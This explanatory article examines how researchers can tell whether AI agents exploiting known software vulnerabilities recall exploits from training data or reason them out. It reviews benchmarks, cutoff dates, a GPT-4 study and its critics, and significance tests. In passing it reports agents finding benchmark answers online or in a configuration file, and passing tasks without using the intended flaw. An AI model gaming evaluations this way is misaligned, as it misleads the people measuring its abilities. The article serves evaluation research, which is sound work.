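# Do AI agents remember exploits or work them out? Study designs that separate the two

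## What is the difference between recalling an exploit and reasoning one out?

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do things the software's owner did not intend, such as reading other people's files or taking over the machine. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw. Since about 2024, researchers have been testing whether AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a command line or a debugger, can produce exploits on their own. They mostly test on old vulnerabilities because they know those flaws are real and can check whether the attack works.

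People have described and patched old vulnerabilities, and sometimes published working attacks on them. Language models are trained on published text, so when an agent exploits an old vulnerability, it may have worked out the attack from the code in front of it, or the attack may have been in its model's training data. This research has faced that doubt since a 2024 study in which GPT-4 exploited published vulnerabilities.

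### From flaw to public exploit

The public record of a vulnerability builds up in stages, so what a model could have read about it depends on where the model's training data stop. A good example is CVE-2024-1086, a flaw in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system that lets someone with an ordinary account take full control. The name is its identifier in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities, which briefly describes each flaw and the software it affects. The bug hunter Notselwyn discovered the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns of Exploited Linux Kernel Vulnerability*. The faulty code was ten years old by then, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Warns of Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability Exploited by Ransomware Gangs* (2025). The 2024 dates below come from CrowdStrike's *Active Exploitation Observed for Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation Vulnerability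 (CVE-2024-1086)* (2024).

| Date | Event | What a model could have read if its data ended just afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | The faulty code enters the kernel | The code, with nothing to mark it as faulty |
| Late January 2024 | Developers patch it | The fix |
| 31 January 2024 | Public disclosure | The description |
| 26 March 2024 | Notselwyn publishes a write-up and a working exploit | The attack itself |
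| Mid-April 2024 | CrowdStrike sees two unknown groups attempt attacks | The attack, and discussion of it |
| 30 May 2024 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw as exploited | The same, with more commentary |

The training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, a model's training data include little or no material. The flaw and its fix were public for 55 days before any exploit was. If a model's cutoff fell within that gap, in late February 2024, its training data could have included the flaw and the fix but not a public exploit. A researcher who sorts vulnerabilities by disclosure date alone would still put this one "before the cutoff", with the cases where recall is supposed to be possible.

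Other vulnerabilities have no such gap. CVE-2024-21626 allows an escape from software containers, the sealed-off compartments in which many servers run programs. According to Snyk's *Leaky Vessels* (2024), a Snyk researcher found the flaw in the week of 20 November 2023, it received its CVE number on 2 January 2024, and the maintainers kept it confidential until 31 January, when they released the patch and the announcement together. The date of a CVE number therefore doesn't reliably show when the public could first read about a flaw. Cyentia's *Kenna Prioritization to Prediction v6* studied vulnerabilities from 2019 that attackers went on to exploit, and found that only 16% followed the most common order of milestones.

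Whether a model could recall an exploit for a more recent flaw depends on when its training data end. An AI tool made by the security firm Theori found the Linux flaw "Copy Fail", CVE-2026-31431, and Theori reported it to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, according to CyberScoop. Theori later published its disclosure and an exploit together, and NewMaxx (2026), in *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), Public PoC for Linux Kernel LPE*, was describing that exploit by 29 April. Claude Fable 5's training data end in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, so that model had no exploit to recall. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 as the end date for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so both could have seen the disclosure and the exploit in training.

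Training cutoff dates are also inexact. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces KEX-bench, a set of 45 tasks on 40 Linux and Windows kernel vulnerabilities, and lists a cutoff for nearly every model tested. It gives February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025. Three of the benchmark's vulnerabilities fall after the earlier date, but only one falls after the later date. The mismatch may arise because Anthropic gives some models two dates, one for reliable knowledge and one for the end of the training data. The end of the training data is the safer choice for a study of recall, since a model might retain an exploit from a period for which its knowledge is otherwise unreliable.

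Even that date does not apply equally to all of a model's training data. *Dated Data* (2024) tested models source by source and reports that the effective cutoff for a given body of text often differs from the official one, partly because new web crawls contain many old pages. *LLMLagBench* (2025) adds that models often have several partial cutoffs, left by different phases of training.

### Four routes to a working exploit

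An agent can produce an exploit by recalling it. In that case, the exploit or a write-up of it was in the model's training data, and the model reproduces it or adapts it to the target.

Runtime lookup means finding the answer during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own evaluation logs for this in 2025. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, it found three instances of GPT-5 solving a task by finding a solution online, and one of OpenAI's o3 doing so. Cutting the internet connection does not prevent lookup completely, because agents also found a Cybench answer that someone had left in a configuration file. Lookup does not depend on the training cutoff, so it can spoil a test even when the vulnerability is newer than the model.

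The tester may also give the agent part of the answer, usually on purpose. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1,507 vulnerabilities and defined four levels of help. The agent must write a proof of concept (PoC), meaning code or input that triggers the vulnerability. A PoC may only crash the program, which is much less than a full exploit does. Here, "public exploit" means a working PoC or attack procedure that anyone can find online. Level 0 is a zero-day setting, in which the agent gets only the vulnerable code and isn't told what the vulnerability is, even if it is publicly known. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, level 2 a record of where the program crashes, and level 3 the patch. Level 3 imitates an attack on a one-day (or N-day) vulnerability, one that is public but that the target's owner has not yet patched.

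The remaining source of an exploit is inference from the code or the live target. In one KEX-bench run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex started from a security patch for a Windows driver, without a PoC. It traced which path through the driver the patch protected, provoked a crash to confirm its guess, and then changed the exact piece of memory the test required. Much of this was surely reasoning, but the flaw dates from 2023, well before the model's cutoff, and the transcript cannot show whether the model already knew where to look. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) found a related problem in question answering. Removing a model's written reasoning drastically widened the accuracy gap between questions it had trained on and questions it had not, so the memorisation was much harder to see when the reasoning was left in.

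A single success rate doesn't show how an agent succeeded. The best agent in KEX-bench, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6, solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks without a PoC. Jang and colleagues had disabled web search and given every agent the same description and patch, so the agents had to rely on memory and inference, but the score is compatible with nearly any mixture of the two. Some successes may not involve the vulnerability at all. CAISI found that several models passed tasks on CVE-Bench, another set of known vulnerabilities, by producing the required effect on the server without using the intended flaw.

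An agent's score also depends on how successes are counted. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in *k* independent attempts. Given a PoC, Codex with GPT-5.4 solved an average of 41% of the Linux tasks per run over five runs, but it solved 21 of the 25 tasks at least once, for a pass@5 of 84%. Neither figure distinguishes exploits the agent recalled from those it reasoned out.

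### A counterfactual definition

An agent's success is exploit recall if the agent would have failed had its model never been trained on the exploit, and exploit reasoning if it would have succeeded anyway.

Research on memorisation already has a formula for this. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined the memorisation of a training text *x* as

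mem(*x*) = E[ M(A(S), *x*) | *x* ∈ S ] − E[ M(A(S), *x*) | *x* ∉ S ]

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, M measures how well that model does on *x*, and E is the average over many subsets and training runs. The formula takes the average performance on *x* when *x* is in the training data and subtracts the average performance when it isn't. Anything the model would have learned from the rest of the data cancels out.

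For exploits, *x* is the published attack and M is the agent's success rate against the vulnerability. As an invented example, suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time and an otherwise identical agent trained without the exploit would succeed 50% of the time. Then 20 percentage points come from recall and 50 from reasoning, but the tester observes only the 70% total.

Under this definition, recall is a share of the success rate, and often nobody could tell whether a particular successful run was recall or reasoning. The definition concerns whether success depends on remembering the exploit, not what happened inside the model. An agent that copies a remembered exploit therefore counts as reasoning if it could have derived the exploit just as reliably. That is an odd description of the run, but it is right for a forecast, because the agent would still succeed where there is nothing to copy.

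Zhang and colleagues point out that deleting one copy of a text from the training data barely changes the model if the text also appears in many other documents. A famous exploit can appear in a blog post, a code repository and several summaries, so the "what if" must involve removing all of them.

The larger obstacle is the cost of training. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three collections of text, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. *TRAP* (2026), a privacy paper, shows that a single pair of models gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. For a frontier model, even one pair would require repeating an enormous training run without the exploits, and outside testers do not have the training data. Every design in this field is therefore a substitute for training that second model.

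### Knowing the bug but not the exploit

A model's knowledge of a target usually falls somewhere between having read the exploit and knowing nothing. It may know the standard ways to attack a class of bug such as "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. It may know the Linux source code well, or remember a CVE description but no attack. It may also have read an exploit for a related flaw. CVE-2023-4206, CVE-2023-4207 and CVE-2023-4623, all in KEX-bench, are use-after-free bugs in the same part of the kernel, so an exploit for one could teach a model a lot about the others.

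Zhang and colleagues borrow a distinction from psychology between episodic memory of particular events and semantic memory of general knowledge. Recall here means only episodic memory, such as remembering this exploit or a write-up of it. Using general knowledge counts as reasoning, as it would for a human expert. The zero-day setting needs a stricter rule because the agent must also find the flaw, and a model that remembers the CVE description already has part of the answer.

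Some tests rule out plain copying. KEX-bench picks a new target address or value for each run. *AgentXploit* (2026), a system for attacking AI agents in controlled tests, counts a success only if the attack runs and an external program accepts the result, so reciting a CVE description does not count. An agent can still remember the method and fill in new numbers, which is also recall if it could not have found the method by itself.

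We separate recall from reasoning this way because they predict different attacks. Recall predicts attacks on systems whose owners have not patched known flaws. Many such systems exist, and ransomware groups were still using CVE-2024-1086 in late 2025, 21 months after the patch. But an attacker could download a public exploit, so a model that recalls it mainly saves time and lowers the skill required. Reasoning predicts attacks on flaws that have no public exploit, including new ones for which defenders have no patch. It also predicts how dangerous the 55 days between the disclosure of CVE-2024-1086 and its public exploit would have been if attackers had had a model that could work out the exploit.

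Agents can plainly reason to some extent. Wang and colleagues' agents found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Jang and colleagues cite thousands found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. No one had published an attack on any of these. But finding a flaw is only part of exploiting it, and these discoveries do not show how much of an agent's score on old vulnerabilities came from memory.

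### Comparing different vulnerabilities, or the same one twice

One way to look for recall is a stratified comparison, which sorts existing cases into groups, such as vulnerabilities from before and after the training cutoff, and compares success rates. If agents do much better on the older group, recall may be the reason. But the groups contain different vulnerabilities, which may differ in difficulty. In KEX-bench, only three vulnerabilities fall after any model's cutoff. They produce 16 combinations of agent, model and task, 13 of which involve Windows tasks. No agent solved more than one in twenty Windows tasks without a proof of concept. A lower score after the cutoff could therefore mean only that Windows tasks are hard, and Jang and colleagues declined to publish a before-and-after rate.

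Sorting vulnerabilities by whether a public exploit exists has the same problem, because those with public exploits are rare and unusual. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 200 real vulnerabilities, cites a figure that 4.2% of 75,807 CVEs had public exploit code within a year. That figure merges two results from *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020), which found exploit code for 4.1% of CVEs (±0.1 points) within 365 days and for 4.2% (3,164 of 75,807) over the study's full six years. The two percentages are close because exploits tend to appear early. The median is two days after publication, though a long tail of late exploits raises the mean to 91 days. The count relies on two exploit repositories and predates agents that write exploits, so the share today may well be higher.

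Householder and colleagues found that exploit code is published far more often for some categories of flaw than for others, so the few per cent of vulnerabilities that have it are not a random sample. Among 473 vulnerabilities from 2019 that attackers went on to use, Cyentia found that more than half already had exploit code available when the CVE was published. Benchmarks also favour flaws with exploit code, because testers need flaws that have been shown to be exploitable. Forty CVEs picked at random would include one or two with a public exploit, whereas Jang and colleagues drew partly on Google's published exploits for their 40 and have a reference PoC for every task.

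An ablation avoids the problem of unlike groups by rerunning the same vulnerabilities with one input removed or degraded, such as the description or the PoC. Difficulty stays fixed, so a drop in success beyond the usual variation between runs measures how much that input helped. But deleting a PoC from the prompt does not delete it from the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. If success collapses without the PoC, the agent evidently could not replace it from memory or by reasoning. If success holds up, the agent may have used either. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own runs without a PoC, which they call "not a decontaminated split".

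## What did the first study of this kind show, and what did its critics find?

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), the study that raised the doubt, came from four computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They gave an agent the CVE descriptions of known flaws and had it attack copies of the affected software. With GPT-4 as its model, the agent exploited 13 of 15 vulnerabilities. The study is small, and today's models are far stronger than GPT-4. But the researchers also split the vulnerabilities at the training cutoff and reran the agent without the descriptions, and these were early versions of two of the main designs in this field. The agent could search the web, which makes both results hard to interpret.

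### The experiment

Fourteen of the vulnerabilities had CVE numbers. The other was ACIDRain, an attack on online shops' databases that two academics described in 2017. Most of the fourteen were in web applications, but they also included one in a Python package and CVE-2024-21626, the container escape described above. Fang and colleagues used only open-source software and dropped any vulnerability they could not reproduce, in some cases because the CVE description was too vague. That rule favours flaws whose public record is detailed enough to follow.

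The agent was simple, with only 91 lines of code. It used ReAct, a common set-up in which the model takes an action, reads the result and picks the next action. Its tools were a web browser, a terminal, a code interpreter, a file editor and web search results. The prompt included instructions to be creative, try different approaches and not give up. The researchers ran the agent with ten models and judged by hand whether each attack had worked.

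GPT-4 exploited 13 of the vulnerabilities at least once in five attempts, a pass@5 of 87%, and succeeded on 40% of single attempts. The other nine models, GPT-3.5 and eight open-source ones, exploited none. They had the same tools and descriptions, so web access was evidently not enough by itself. Fang and colleagues thought these models were much worse at using tools.

GPT-4 failed on Iris, a web application it could not navigate, and on Hertzbeat, whose detailed description is in Chinese. The researchers suspected that the Chinese text confused the agent, whose prompt was in English.

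### The split at the cutoff

Fang and colleagues give GPT-4's knowledge cutoff as 6 November 2023, which puts 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities after it. GPT-4 exploited nine of those 11, or 82%. Its only two failures were in this newer group, so it must have exploited all four older ones.

The gap between GPT-4's 100% success rate on the older vulnerabilities and its 82% on the newer ones isn't a sign of recall. If the disclosure date made no difference and the two failures fell at random among the 15 vulnerabilities, both would still land in the newer group 52% of the time. With only four older cases, the comparison could have detected only a huge effect. GPT-4 would have had to succeed on no more than 3 of the 11 newer cases for the difference to be significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for samples this small.

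Nine of GPT-4's successes were on newer vulnerabilities. If its training data ended before these were disclosed, it very probably had no exploits to remember. Fang and colleagues make this point about the Python package, for which GPT-4 wrote working attack code although the published exploit was too recent to be in its training data. So most of the successes did not need recall, though it may have helped with the four older ones.

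All of this depends on the cutoff date, and 6 November 2023 is almost certainly wrong. OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo that day, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI DevDay*. OpenAI's launch announcement described the model as having knowledge "up to April 2023", and Microsoft's *gpt 4* catalogue page gives the same month for the end of its training data. The launch version was named gpt-4-1106-preview after the launch date, which may explain the mistake. The study's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens also suggest that it used GPT-4 Turbo, since the original GPT-4 cost two to three times as much.

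An April cutoff moves two cases into the newer group, both of them flaws in a WordPress plugin listed under CVE-2023-1119 and dated 10 July 2023. The agent's success rate is then 2 of 2 before the cutoff and 11 of 13 after it. Fang and colleagues don't name the exact version they used, and a later preview of GPT-4 Turbo cost the same. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo Preview* page gives that preview a cutoff of 1 December 2023. Using that date would leave the study's split of four older and 11 newer vulnerabilities unchanged, because none dates from the weeks between the study's cutoff and 1 December. The evidence against memory holds under either date and is slightly stronger under the April one. The April date would make the before-and-after comparison even weaker, though, since it would rest on only two older vulnerabilities.

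### Taking away the description

Fang and colleagues then withheld the CVE description, so the agent had to find the flaw as well as exploit it. GPT-4's pass@5 fell from 87% to 7%, or one vulnerability out of 15. They concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting one.

A less quoted result complicates that conclusion. Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right vulnerability in 33.3% of cases (five of the 15), but it exploited only one of the five. If the description had only told the agent where the flaw was, GPT-4 should have exploited the flaws it found by itself at about the same 87% rate as it did with the description, or about four of the five. Perhaps the description also supplied details that the attack needed, or a name to search for.

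The numbers are too small to settle this. A flaw counted as identified if the agent found it in any of five attempts, so the agent may have had only one real chance to exploit each flaw it found. With one chance at each of five flaws, and GPT-4's usual 40% success rate per attempt, it would exploit one or none about a third of the time.

Fang and colleagues also report that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the 11 vulnerabilities from after the cutoff, but no fraction of 11 gives that figure. Five would be 45.5% and six would be 54.5%. Five of nine does give 55.6%, and GPT-4 exploited nine of the newer vulnerabilities when it had the description, so they may have divided by that number, but they don't explain the figure. If these are the same five identifications as in the overall figure, GPT-4 identified none of the older vulnerabilities, which is the reverse of what we would expect if it were recalling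 them. That could easily be chance, since five identifications scattered at random would all fall among the newer 11 about 15% of the time.

The agent's behaviour suggests a more mundane reason for the collapse. On CVE-2024-24524, a flaw in the website-building program flusity-CMS, it listed several kinds of attack, typically picked one, and tried variations of it without going back to the others. It took nearly as many steps without the description (21.3 on average) as with it (24.3). Fang and colleagues suspected that the agent was running out of room in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and that a separate planner would help.

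### Rohlf's objection

Ten days after the paper's date, the security researcher Chris Rohlf published a reply, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024). He had already disputed the group's previous paper that February, in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*. In the new reply, he reported that he had looked for public exploits for the vulnerabilities in the study and found them for 11. They were easy to find because the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's annotated version of the CVE list, linked to every one of them from the vulnerability's official entry. Most were only a few lines long.

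The agent could search the web, so it could have found them too. It may not even have needed to search, since The Register reported that the agents could follow links in the CVE descriptions.

The 9 of 11 result therefore doesn't show that the agent worked out the exploits itself. A disclosure date after the cutoff rules out memory, but an agent tested in the spring of 2024 could have looked up a page from February 2024. Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) described the agent as having "only their security advisories to go on", which the study had not established.

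In the text of his reply, Rohlf doesn't say how the 11 vulnerabilities with public exploits overlap with the 11 from after the cutoff. He found no exploit for four of the 15. Even if all four were among the nine newer successes, the other five had a public exploit that the agent could have looked up. The totals are also evidence that lookup doesn't explain every success. GPT-4 failed on only two vulnerabilities, so it must have exploited at least two of the four for which Rohlf found nothing. One of the four is probably ACIDRain, which has no CVE entry that could link to an exploit, though the 2017 paper on it would have been some help.

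Rohlf found exploits for 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities, far above the rate of about 4% that Householder and colleagues found for CVEs in general, though he counted any exploit he could find. He suspected that the core problem was choosing vulnerabilities that were easy to reproduce. The same practice tilts other benchmarks towards flaws with exploit code.

The run without the description doesn't answer this critic's objection, because one would expect the fall from 87% to 7% whether the agent had mostly been copying public exploits or reasoning from the description. Withholding the description also withheld the flaw's name and the links, and an agent that doesn't know which vulnerability it is facing can't look up the exploit for it.

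Rohlf went further and argued that GPT-4 was "seamlessly joining existing content and code snippets". His evidence for this is weaker, since he showed that the agent could have copied but not that it did. A list of the pages it opened would have done much to settle the question, but Fang and colleagues published no code or transcripts. They offered the prompt only on request because OpenAI had asked them not to release it. Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology told Gregory (2024) that the 87% might be an overstatement, and he also wanted to see the code and more detail about the experiments.

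Rohlf proposed a better test, in which GPT-4 gets the CVE description but no internet access. When he tried it, GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail about the target system that the public exploits include. He doesn't name the vulnerability, but the missing detail fits CVE-2024-21626.

Rohlf's trial proves little because it covered one vulnerability, he doesn't say how many attempts he made, and he mentions no tools or live target. An agent working on a real machine might have found the missing detail by trial and error. In the original study, GPT-4 averaged 10.6 steps on CVE-2024-21626, the fewest for any of the 15 vulnerabilities. It may have needed so few because it had read the answer online, or because the attack was easy to work out. Rohlf himself describes the exploit as a simple command line.

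### The follow-up with teams of agents

The Illinois group's next study came closer to the test Rohlf wanted, though it does not cite him. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) replaced the single agent with a team. A planner explores the website and decides what to try, a manager picks which specialists to send, and each specialist attempts one kind of attack. This design was meant to keep the system from getting stuck on its first idea, as the single agent tended to.

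Zhu and colleagues tested the team of agents on 14 web vulnerabilities published between 1 February and 24 May 2024, four of which came from the earlier study. According to OpenAI, the training data for the model they used, gpt-4-0125-preview, run to December 2023, so this time every vulnerability was newer than the model's training data. They withheld the descriptions and write that they "manually ensured that the agents did not search for the vulnerabilities", but don't explain how.

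Each specialist had five or six documents to help it, mostly general guides to a type of attack, and the prompts supplied necessary information such as a user account. By the definition used here, using general guides still counts as reasoning.

The team succeeded on 42% of the 14 vulnerabilities, or about six, within five attempts (pass@5), and on 18% of single attempts. *AutoPentest* (2025) describes an earlier version of the study with 15 vulnerabilities and a 53% success rate, so the headline figure fell before publication.

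Some of the best evidence comes from accounts of individual runs. In one, the team of agents exploited CVE-2024-24524, the flusity-CMS flaw on which the single agent had tended to get stuck without a description. The model could not have remembered that attack, and nobody had told the team about the flaw. If the check on searching was reliable, the team had not looked the attack up either. In another run on flusity-CMS, a specialist agent exploited a different flaw from the one in the CVE record, which an agent copying the published attack would have had no reason to do.

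In the first study, GPT-4 exploited CVE-2024-25635, a flaw in the ticketing system alf.io, when it had the description and web search. The team failed to exploit the same flaw because the attack depends on an address that appears nowhere on the website. GPT-4 must have got that address elsewhere, possibly from the description or a public exploit.

Zhu and colleagues also found copying in the logs when they ran the team with OpenAI's later model o3. Pass@5 was 36%, about one vulnerability fewer. In 30% of attempts, o3 ran commands straight from the supplied documents without adapting them to the target, and many of those attempts requested pages that did not exist. Reading the first study's logs in the same way could have shown how often GPT-4 used public exploits.

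The table compares the conditions in the two studies. The follow-up's single-agent figures marked "about" are calculated from the ratios that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Study and agent | CVE description | Web search | Newer than the model's data | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, single agent | Given | Available | 11 or 13 of 15 | 87% |
| Fang and colleagues, single agent | Withheld | Apparently available | 11 or 13 of 15 | 7% |
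| Zhu and colleagues, team | Withheld | Not used, by their account | 14 of 14 | 42% |
| Zhu and colleagues, single agent | Withheld | Not stated | 14 of 14 | About 21% |
| Zhu and colleagues, single agent | Given, with the vulnerable addresses | Not stated | 14 of 14 | About 75% |

The agent team's 42% largely answers the part of Rohlf's objection about whether GPT-4 could exploit anything without an existing attack to copy. It could on some web applications, although outsiders still have to trust what the researchers say about searching, because they again withheld their code and prompts. But the team also had to find the flaws, which made its task harder than the original agent's, so we cannot tell from its score how much of the original 87% came from lookup.

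The last row of the table comes closest to the test Rohlf proposed. Zhu and colleagues mention their check on searching only when they describe the team's specialists, and they don't say whether it covered the single agent. If the single agent in that row could not search the web, GPT-4 exploited about three quarters of the new vulnerabilities from their descriptions and the addresses to attack. In that case, lookup was not the main reason for the first study's high score.

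## Do agents do better on vulnerabilities disclosed before their training cutoff?

Three later studies made this comparison with more vulnerabilities than the GPT-4 study had, and none found a statistically significant difference between older and newer ones. This is limited evidence against recall, because the comparisons are imprecise and none of them sorts vulnerabilities by the date an exploit appeared. The studies provide stronger evidence that agents can succeed without recall, because the agents also reproduced many flaws that became public after their models' cutoffs.

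### The three comparisons

Wang and colleagues split the 1,507 vulnerabilities in CyberGym by whether they were disclosed before or after a model's training cutoff. The vulnerabilities date from January 2017 to 21 April 2025 and all come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs and records the ones that cause crashes. The OpenHands agent received the code and a short description of the flaw, and had to write an input that crashed the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched one. The researchers compared results for the four models that had more than 50 vulnerabilities after their cutoffs.

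For SEC-bench, Lee and colleagues randomly drew 15 vulnerabilities from before the cutoff and 15 from after it. They used GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku because both have early cutoffs, so there were more vulnerabilities from after the cutoff to test on.

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called K-REPRO on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel. K-REPRO gives an agent a security patch and asks it for a proof of concept (PoC), a program that crashes the unpatched kernel. The flaws come from KernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards researchers for demonstrating Linux exploits, so each was already known to be exploitable. The researchers used GPT-5.1 Codex Max at its highest reasoning setting and GPT-5.1 Codex at a medium one. They give 30 September 2024 as the training cutoff for both. The system restricted internet access, and the prompt told the agent not to search for PoCs.

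The table gives results for writing PoCs. The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, explained below. We calculated the two SEC-bench p-values ourselves because Lee and colleagues used a different test.

| Benchmark and model | Success before the cutoff | Success after the cutoff | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 0.87 |
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.13 |
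| CyberGym, GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 0.86 |
| CyberGym, o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 0.77 |
| K-REPRO, GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 58.6% (34 of 58) | 52.4% (22 of 42) | 0.55 |
| K-REPRO, GPT-5.1 Codex | 48.3% (28 of 58) | 45.2% (19 of 42) | 0.84 |
| SEC-bench, GPT-4o | 6.7% (1 of 15) | 0% (0 of 15) | 1.00 |
| SEC-bench, Claude 3 Haiku | 0% (0 of 15) | 0% (0 of 15) | 1.00 |

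Success was higher on the older vulnerabilities in four rows and on the newer ones in three, with one tie. SEC-bench also had the models write patches, and those results were also mixed. GPT-4o fixed five of the 15 older vulnerabilities and six of the newer ones, while Claude 3 Haiku fixed three older and two newer ones.

These eight rows are not all independent tests, because some use the same vulnerabilities. In CyberGym, each model's newer group is every vulnerability disclosed after a certain date, so the 88 newer cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are also among the 142 for GPT-4.1. If those 88 are unusually easy or hard, all four comparisons are affected. K-REPRO used the same 100 flaws for both models, which come from the same family.

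### Were the older and newer flaws equally hard?

An agent that remembered nothing would still do better on the older group if those flaws were easier. Pu and colleagues checked for this most carefully. They looked at race conditions, which are bugs that appear only when two operations happen with particular timing. GPT-5.1 Codex Max reproduced 29% of these and 64% of the rest, so an uneven split could easily have created or hidden a gap. Race conditions made up nearly the same share of both groups, 24.1% of the older and 23.8% of the newer. Out-of-bounds bugs, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, were easier than average and made up 15.5% of the older group and 17.5% of the newer one.

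Some differences between the two groups could remain. The patches came with developers' notes, and the agents did better when these notes were more informative, but Pu and colleagues do not say whether the notes were equally informative in both.

Wang and colleagues compared the lengths of the reference PoCs because agents struggled with flaws that needed long inputs. The distributions of lengths were very similar before and after the cutoff. An effect from the source of the vulnerabilities is harder to rule out. The researchers took 1,368 vulnerabilities, dated up to 31 July 2024, from an existing collection called ARVO, and gathered 139 more recent ones themselves. GPT-4.1's newer group has 142 vulnerabilities, so nearly all of them must come from the second batch. Any difference in how the two batches were assembled would look like an effect of the cutoff.

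GPT-4.1 is the only CyberGym model that did worse on the newer flaws, falling from 9.7% to 5.6%. o4-mini, which has exactly the same split of older and newer cases, did slightly better on the newer ones. This suggests that the newer batch isn't simply harder, but the evidence is weak because o4-mini succeeded on only four of the newer cases. Without the descriptions, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of all the vulnerabilities and 3.5% of the newer ones (5 of 142). If it remembered the older flaws well, we would expect a lower rate on the newer ones, though again the numbers are tiny.

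### How Fisher's exact test works

Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. It can be applied, for example, to the results for GPT-5.1 Codex Max in K-REPRO.

| | Reproduced | Not reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched before the cutoff | 34 | 24 | 58 |
| Patched after the cutoff | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

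Suppose the date makes no difference. The 56 successes then fall at random among the 100 vulnerabilities, and on average 32.5 of them land in the older group. The actual number was 34. With the totals held fixed, the probability of exactly *k* successes in the older group is

P(*k*) = C(58, *k*) × C(42, 56 − *k*) / C(100, 56)

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*. The top of the fraction counts the ways to place *k* successes in the older group and the rest in the newer one. The bottom counts all the ways to place 56 successes among 100 vulnerabilities.

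The test adds the probabilities of all splits that are no more likely than the observed one. Splits with 34 or more successes in the older group have a combined probability of about 34%, and those with 30 or fewer have about 21%, which gives a p-value of 0.55. If the date had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

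By the same calculation, with 34 successes in the older group, the difference would have been significant only if the agent had reproduced 15 or fewer of the 42 newer flaws, a drop from 59% to 36%. A drop to 40%, or 17 of 42, would not have been significant.

SEC-bench had almost no chance of detecting recall in PoC writing. With no successes after the cutoff, GPT-4o would have needed at least five out of 15 before it for the difference to be statistically significant (five gives p = 0.042, four gives p = 0.10). That is a 33% success rate, but GPT-4o with the same agent software solved 3.8% of a larger sample of 80 SEC-bench vulnerabilities. The best agent on the full benchmark solved only 18%.

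Lee and colleagues instead used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and got p = 0.27. That test is for matched pairs, such as the same patient before and after a treatment. The older and newer vulnerabilities are different flaws with no natural pairing, and the researchers do not explain what they paired, so their result adds little to the raw counts.

### How much recall could the studies have missed?

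A high p-value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of differences that the data do not rule out at the usual 5% level.

The intervals below use Newcombe's method, which is more reliable than the simplest textbook formula when success rates are low. A positive gap means the agent did better on the older vulnerabilities. The last column divides the upper end of each interval by the success rate on the older group, which gives a rough upper limit on the share of successes on older vulnerabilities that could have depended on recall. This limit assumes that the two groups were equally hard and that the dates sorted the vulnerabilities correctly.

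| Benchmark and model | Gap in percentage points | 95% interval | Largest share of older successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.6 | −9 to +5 | 43% |
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | +4.1 | −1 to +7 | 75% |
| CyberGym, GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | −0.2 | −7 to +4 | 49% |
| CyberGym, o4-mini | −0.4 | −5 to +2 | 65% |
| K-REPRO, GPT-5.1 Codex Max | +6.2 | −13 to +25 | 43% |
| K-REPRO, GPT-5.1 Codex | +3.0 | −16 to +22 | 45% |

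CyberGym's intervals are narrow in percentage points, but its success rates are also low, so even a small gap could represent a large share of the successes. For GPT-4.1, a gap of 7 points would mean that about three quarters of its successes on older vulnerabilities depended on recall. The interval for GPT-5.1 Codex Max is far wider in points, but its upper end corresponds to a smaller share of the successes. All six results are consistent with two fifths of the successes on older vulnerabilities coming from memory.

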